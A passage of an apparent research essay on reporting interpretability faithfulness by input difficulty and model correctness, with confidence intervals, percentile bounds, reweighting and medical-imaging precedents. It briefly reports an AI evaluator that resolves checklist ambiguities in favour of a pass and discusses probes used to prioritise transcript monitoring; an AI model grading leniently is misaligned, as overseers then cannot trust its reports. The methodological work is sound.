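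A search for the worst inputs can still suggest a stratum. The natural next step after uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's search would be to define a group of prompts about romantic objects and score the IOI circuit on new prompts from that group. Their prompts used only eight objects, so the new test should include others. Researchers should decide whether a ring, one of the eight, counts as romantic before they see the scores for prompts that mention it.

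Some interpretability studies already fix other choices in advance. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) rules out choosing the layer where an intervention works and then reporting that it works there. *Causal Structure is Inducible but Functionally Decoupled* (2026) archived its pass criteria before collecting the data and specified what would happen if a claim failed. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* tested 15 hypotheses about small recurrent networks against preset thresholds, and 13 failed.

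The label check matters most in the hard group, where wrong labels tend to be most common. People who relabel these inputs should not see the model's answers, and researchers should report how many labels changed.

### How small strata mislead

Suppose an explanation matches the model on 40 of 50 hard inputs. The match rate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 89%. The explanation might fail on a third of such inputs or on a ninth. This figure comes from the Wilson method, which *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) used for its proportions. For an observed rate $\hat p$ among $n$ inputs, with $z=1.96$, the interval is

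$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Matches | Inputs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 160 | 200 | 74% to 85% |
| 640 | 800 | 77% to 83% |
| 2,560 | 3,200 | 79% to 81% |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many inputs. Even a score of 50 out of 50 gives a 95% confidence interval of 93% to 100%.

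These intervals are valid only if researchers choose the number of inputs in advance. If they keep checking the result and stop when it looks good, the true error rate is higher than 5%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides intervals that stay valid however often researchers check. With these, 102 prompts were enough to show that 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small recover, on average, at least 90% of the model's behaviour on the IOI task. A cruder method that also allows repeated checks needed 1,875 prompts. Asiaee limited each prompt's recovery to between 0% and 100%, so an overshoot like those Miller and colleagues found would count as 100%.

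Reporting an interval for each stratum also raises the chance that at least one interval misses the true value. With six independent 95% intervals, that chance is about 26%. Asiaee suggests dividing the permitted error among the comparisons, which makes each of six intervals about a third wider.

All these intervals assume a fixed explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that resampling the data used to find circuits changed the circuits, whose outputs did not match the model's on 44% of inputs on average. Researchers can include the variation between circuits in their intervals by repeating the search on several resampled datasets and scoring each resulting circuit on every stratum.

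### Oversampling rare inputs

In the invented data introduced earlier, 90% of inputs are typical, 8% are hard and 2% are rare. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about 60 rare inputs, so the result for that group would be uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. Sampling 1,000 inputs from each group instead would reduce that uncertainty to about 3 points.

The plain average over this new sample would be 69%, because it gives rare inputs far too much weight. To recover the overall figure, researchers multiply each group's match rate $m_k$ by its real share $w_k$ and add up the results:

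$$\sum_k w_k m_k=0.90\times 98\%+0.08\times 80\%+0.02\times 30\%=95.2\%$$

This overall figure is uncertain by about 0.8 points either way, almost the same as with 3,000 random inputs. Finding the rare inputs takes the most effort, since collecting 1,000 of them means screening about 50,000 inputs. Screening is easy if a word count can identify the rare ones, but not if a person has to read every input.

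The overall figure depends on the share of each kind of input. If 5% of a user's inputs were rare and 87% typical, the same explanation would match on 93.2% of them. Anyone with the separate scores can calculate this figure for their own inputs.

Asiaee describes a version in which researchers progressively shift the sampling towards likely failures and weight each result by its intended sampling probability divided by its actual one. This keeps the overall estimate unbiased, but it took more trials than ordinary sampling in Asiaee's tests. Ordinary sampling needed a median of 88 trials to show that a poor explanation scored below 70%, while the better of the two directed methods needed 118. To show that a good explanation scored at least 90%, they needed 1,217 and 1,708 trials respectively. The poor explanation failed almost half the time, so its failures were easy to find without directed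 sampling. Asiaee also directed the choice of internal changes rather than the choice of inputs, so the tests provide little evidence about oversampling rare inputs.

### Bounding the large failures

A match rate counts failures but ignores their size. For a score such as KL divergence, researchers may also want to know how large the failures get. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's bound for high percentiles works as follows:

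1. Draw $n$ independent inputs and sort them from the smallest divergence to the largest.
2. To bound the $p$-th percentile, choose a small margin $\epsilon$ and take the value at position $\lceil(p+\epsilon)n\rceil$ in the list.
3. Call this value $\hat x_p$ and the true percentile $x_p$. The chance that the bound holds is

$$\Pr(\hat x_p\ge x_p)=F\bigl(\lceil(p+\epsilon)n\rceil-1;\,n,\,p\bigr)$$

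Here $F(k;n,p)$ is the probability of at most $k$ successes in $n$ trials that each succeed with probability $p$. The formula works because each input falls below the true percentile with probability $p$, and the bound fails only if unusually many inputs do.

With 1,282 inputs and a margin of 0.01, the researchers can be 95% confident that no more than 5% of inputs from the same source have a divergence larger than the 1,231st smallest in the sample.

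| Percentile | Confidence | Margin | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 95% | 0.04 | 59 |
| 95th | 95% | 0.01 | 1,282 |
| 95th | 99% | 0.01 | 2,437 |
| 99th | 95% | 0.005 | 1,049 |
| 99.9th | 99.9% | 0.0005 | 31,236 |

With 59 inputs, the bound is the largest value in the sample. The chance that all 59 fall below the 95th percentile is $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%. A small stratum can therefore give a bound, but probably a loose one. By the same reasoning, bounding the 99th percentile with 95% confidence takes at least 299 inputs, so the 200 rare inputs in the invented data would not be enough.

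The inputs have to be independent. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's million pairs reused the same prompts many times, so they suggest treating the pairs as only 1,000 independent samples. That gives about 92% confidence for the 95th percentile at a margin of 0.01.

### When the model is wrong

A low match rate on hard inputs could mean that the explanation is worse there, or only that the model makes more errors there and the explanation fits errors badly at every difficulty level. Zhang and colleagues' IOI circuits, for example, missed most of the model's errors. Researchers can tell the two apart by splitting each stratum by whether the model was right.

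Many studies avoid the question by keeping only the inputs that the model gets right. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) measured how this affects a related kind of score. They tested whether a language model's answer to an arithmetic problem changed as it should when they intervened on a step of the reasoning. With GLM-5.3 and 1,000 problems, the score was 7.4 percentage points higher on problems the model had originally answered correctly than on all problems.

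If $A$ is 1 when the answer changes as it should and 0 otherwise, and $C$ is 1 when the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise, the difference is exactly

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,C)}{P(C=1)}$$

The difference is zero only if correctness and the score are uncorrelated. When Pan and Pan grouped the problems by the number of operations, differences between the groups accounted for 42.8% of the gap. The rest came from problems with the same number of operations, so grouping problems by difficulty does not replace splitting them by correctness.

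### AUROC and KL divergence across strata

A probe can have a high overall AUROC even if it performs at chance within each difficulty level. Suppose half of a set of statements are easy and half are hard, with 90% of the easy ones true and 90% of the hard ones false. A probe that detects only difficulty and scores easy statements higher has an AUROC of 0.90 overall but 0.5 within each group.

Conversely, a probe can have an AUROC of 1 in every stratum and still fail on hard statements when all strata share a threshold. Suppose it scores easy true statements 4, easy false ones 2, hard true ones 1 and hard false ones −1. An alarm threshold of 3 would separate the easy statements perfectly but label every hard statement false. Researchers should therefore report each stratum's AUROC, along with its catch rate and false-alarm rate at a single shared threshold.

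KL divergence has a different problem, because its size depends on how certain the model is. These two invented cases each have two possible answers:

| Model's probabilities | Circuit's probabilities | KL divergence | Same top answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and 1% | 80% and 20% | 0.18 | Yes |
| 52% and 48% | 48% and 52% | 0.003 | No |

On hard inputs the model's probabilities are often close together, so a circuit can have a low divergence from the model and still give a different answer. Reporting the match rate alongside the divergence reveals when this happens. The number of valid answers also affects the divergence, as the late years in the greater-than task showed. To account for this, researchers can run a random circuit of the same size on the same stratum, which shows how large the divergence gets when the circuit explains nothing.

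### A complete example

The table below splits the invented data by whether the model answered correctly. The 10,000 inputs are a random sample, so the totals don't need reweighting.

| Stratum | Model's answer | Inputs | Matches | Match rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Right | 8,900 | 8,790 | 98.8% | 98.5% to 99.0% |
| Typical | Wrong | 100 | 30 | 30% | 22% to 40% |
| Hard | Right | 500 | 460 | 92% | 89% to 94% |
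| Hard | Wrong | 300 | 180 | 60% | 54% to 65% |
| Rare | Right | 150 | 45 | 30% | 23% to 38% |
| Rare | Wrong | 50 | 15 | 30% | 19% to 44% |
| All | Right | 9,550 | 9,295 | 97.3% | 97.0% to 97.6% |
| All | Wrong | 450 | 225 | 50% | 45% to 55% |
| All | Either | 10,000 | 9,520 | 95.2% | 94.8% to 95.6% |

The explanation's match rate falls from 98% on typical inputs to 80% on hard ones, but much of that drop comes from the model's errors. The model gets 37.5% of the hard inputs wrong, compared with about 1% of the typical ones. If it also got only about 1% of the hard inputs wrong, the explanation would match on about 92% of them.

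The model gets 75% of the rare inputs right, so it evidently has some way of answering them, but the explanation matches the model only 30% of the time, whether the model is right or wrong. The model may use a different mechanism on these inputs, or the explanation may lack a few parts that matter only for them. A good next test is to build a second explanation from rare inputs and run each explanation on the other's inputs, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did with their copying circuits.

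A wrong label can put an input in the wrong row. Suppose people check the 300 hard inputs labeled as errors and find that the model was right on 60 of them, and the explanation matched 55 of those 60. After those 60 are moved, the match rate on hard successes stays at 92%, while the rate on hard errors falls from 60% to 52%.

These results support the claim that the explanation is faithful on typical and hard inputs that the model answers correctly, with match rates of about 99% and 92%. They don't support that claim for rare inputs or for most of the model's errors on typical inputs, so "the explanation is 95% faithful" is too broad.

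The claim should also specify the ablation. Asiaee tested a small digit-reading network that had been simplified by keeping only 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each kept unit had a 10% chance of taking its value from another image, the simplified network gave the same answer as the original 99.0% of the time. With a 50% chance, agreement fell to 68.9%.

### Precedents from medicine and fairness

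Medical researchers found the same problem in image classifiers. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses "hidden stratification" for data that contains unrecognized groups on which a model may do much worse. Its main example is a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, with an overall AUROC of 0.87. The AUROC was 0.94 on patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, but only 0.77 on untreated patients, who are the ones in danger. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the model had probably learned to look for the drain.

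A radiologist found this group by reviewing the model's errors. The researchers also clustered the X-rays automatically by the model's internal features. In the high-error cluster, 17% of the collapsed lungs had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so clustering would have helped reveal the problem. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same method barely separated the groups the researchers already knew about. Strata fixed in advance can miss an important group, and neither reviewing errors nor clustering is sure to find it.

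The hip-fracture results show how imprecise estimates from small groups can be. The model detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90% of subtle ones. Because there were only 38 subtle fractures, the interval around the 90% figure runs from about 76% to 96%.

According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), the standard way to look for systematic failures in medical imaging is to split test data by recorded attributes, but this misses unrecorded differences, such as variations in how a hospital takes its images.

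Research on fairness and robustness often reports worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group a model handles worst. Muhamed and colleagues used it for their classifier of professors and nurses. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that methods that train for it directly generally need at least some information about group membership. When groups are small, the lowest observed score tends to fall below the true one. If an explanation's true match rate were 80% in each of ten strata of 50 inputs each, the lowest observed rate would be about 71% on average. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends reporting group sizes and uncertainty next to the overall score, and argues that no single way of averaging is right for every claim.

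Model cards, the short documents that developers publish with a model, popularized a similar idea, which is to break down results by group and condition. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) extends the approach to individual evaluations and recommends including sensitivity analyses and guidance on which interpretations of a result are valid.

### Unit tests and axioms for explanations

Two recent proposals test interpretability claims more strictly than a single faithfulness score does. *When Circuits Are Too Broad* proposes "mechanistic unit tests" for claims that a circuit or feature is responsible for a behaviour:

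- The effect should survive changes of wording that don't matter.
- It should disappear on matched negatives, which are inputs that look similar but don't call for the behaviour.
- Intervening on the circuit should do little damage to other behaviour.
- The circuit should do better than cheap alternatives of the same size.

In a small pilot on a reduced version of GPT-2, looking only at evidence about the target behaviour could hide failures involving particular words and negation. It would therefore be useful to report results on matched negatives as a separate stratum. Kramár and colleagues used harmless lookalike prompts in much the same way when testing misuse probes.

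Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, start from explanations that describe a model as a series of steps. One of their examples is a two-layer model that decides whether a logical formula can be true. According to the explanation, the first layer works out the formula's clauses, and the second tries out possible values for the variables. They require four things:

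1. When the explanation runs from the input up to any step, its result agrees with what the model's activations represent at that point.
2. When a step of the explanation starts from the model's own activations, it gives the same result as the model's step.
3. Replacing everything in the model up to some step with the explanation's version leaves the final answer unchanged.
4. Replacing a single step in this way also leaves the answer unchanged.

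Each requirement has to hold on at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of inputs from a stated source. The first and third requirements catch errors that add up across steps. If an explanation has ten steps and each is wrong on 2% of inputs, the whole explanation can be wrong on up to 20%.

The error rate $\epsilon$ is still an average, so it can be low despite failures on rare inputs. Researchers can fix this without changing the axioms by treating each stratum as a separate source of inputs and reporting an error rate for each.

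Similarly, *Design Principles*, part of an online framework for judging circuit claims called Mechanistic Validity, rejects any single score for a circuit's quality, because circuits with the same score can have very different weaknesses. The framework's *Criterion E5* lists testing a circuit only on the prompt templates used to find it as a common failure.

### How common such reporting is

Bayat Makou and colleagues broke down their results by word frequency, Poulis and colleagues by the number of cities in a list, and Zhang and colleagues by whether the model was right. But there is no shared standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that different interpretability methods still use incompatible metrics, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) finds no consensus on how to judge whether an explanation is complete or generalizes. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability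 methods, has four tasks, chosen partly to cover different levels of difficulty. This allows comparisons between easy and hard tasks, but not between easy and hard inputs within a task.

The closest thing to a count of how often papers report results by difficulty is an audit of whether they state the assumptions behind their causal claims. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten well-known papers. None had a section on these assumptions, and neither did any of 30 papers in a follow-up, though the follow-up relied on titles and abstracts and could easily have missed such a section. None of the ten included what Lin and Liu counted as a test that could have falsified its claim, and three had a partial sensitivity analysis. Lin and Liu picked the ten papers by hand and don't present the results as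 an estimate for the whole field. If papers rarely state their assumptions or try to falsify their claims, they probably don't often report results by difficulty either.

### Objections

Reporting results by difficulty adds little computing for a circuit in a small model, since running 3,000 inputs twice each takes far less work than testing the million pairs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used. The greater demand is on people's time. But as Palumbo and colleagues point out, comparing an explanation with the model doesn't require correct answers, so researchers can sort inputs by rarity and score each group without labelling anything. They need labels only to separate the model's successes from its errors, and can start with the small groups.

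A more serious objection is that researchers can choose strata that make their results look better. In the example, merging the hard and rare inputs into one "atypical" group would give a match rate of 70% and hide the 30% rate. Registering the strata in advance helps, and so does using a difficulty measure that someone else published. Publishing the score for every input helps even more, because critics can then regroup the inputs.

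Automated checks are a weaker safeguard. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model reads a circuit explanation and checks whether it provides evidence for each item on a list. Such a tool could detect that difficulty strata are missing, but it probably couldn't detect that researchers had chosen their strata after seeing the results. The AI evaluator in *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) tended to resolve ambiguities in its checklist in favor of a pass, so an item worded only as "reports results by difficulty" would be too vague.

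Some aims don't require reporting results by difficulty. *The endgame for mechanistic interpretability* contrasts Neel Nanda, who favours partial explanations that prove useful on real models, with Leo Gao, who wants circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. On Nanda's view, a good average may be enough to choose between two ways of changing a model's tone, though it should at least come from new prompts. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* compared pairs of equally large circuits for the greater-than task and found that the one with the higher faithfulness score under zero ablation sometimes did worse on held-out prompts, by about 25 percentage points in those cases.

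People can also start using the same explanation for a different purpose. A developer who uses a probe to decide which transcripts people should read first can accept good average performance, because people will still read the others. If the developer later stops reading the transcripts with low scores, nobody will see the cases the probe misses, so the developer needs to judge the probe by its error rate on rare inputs instead.
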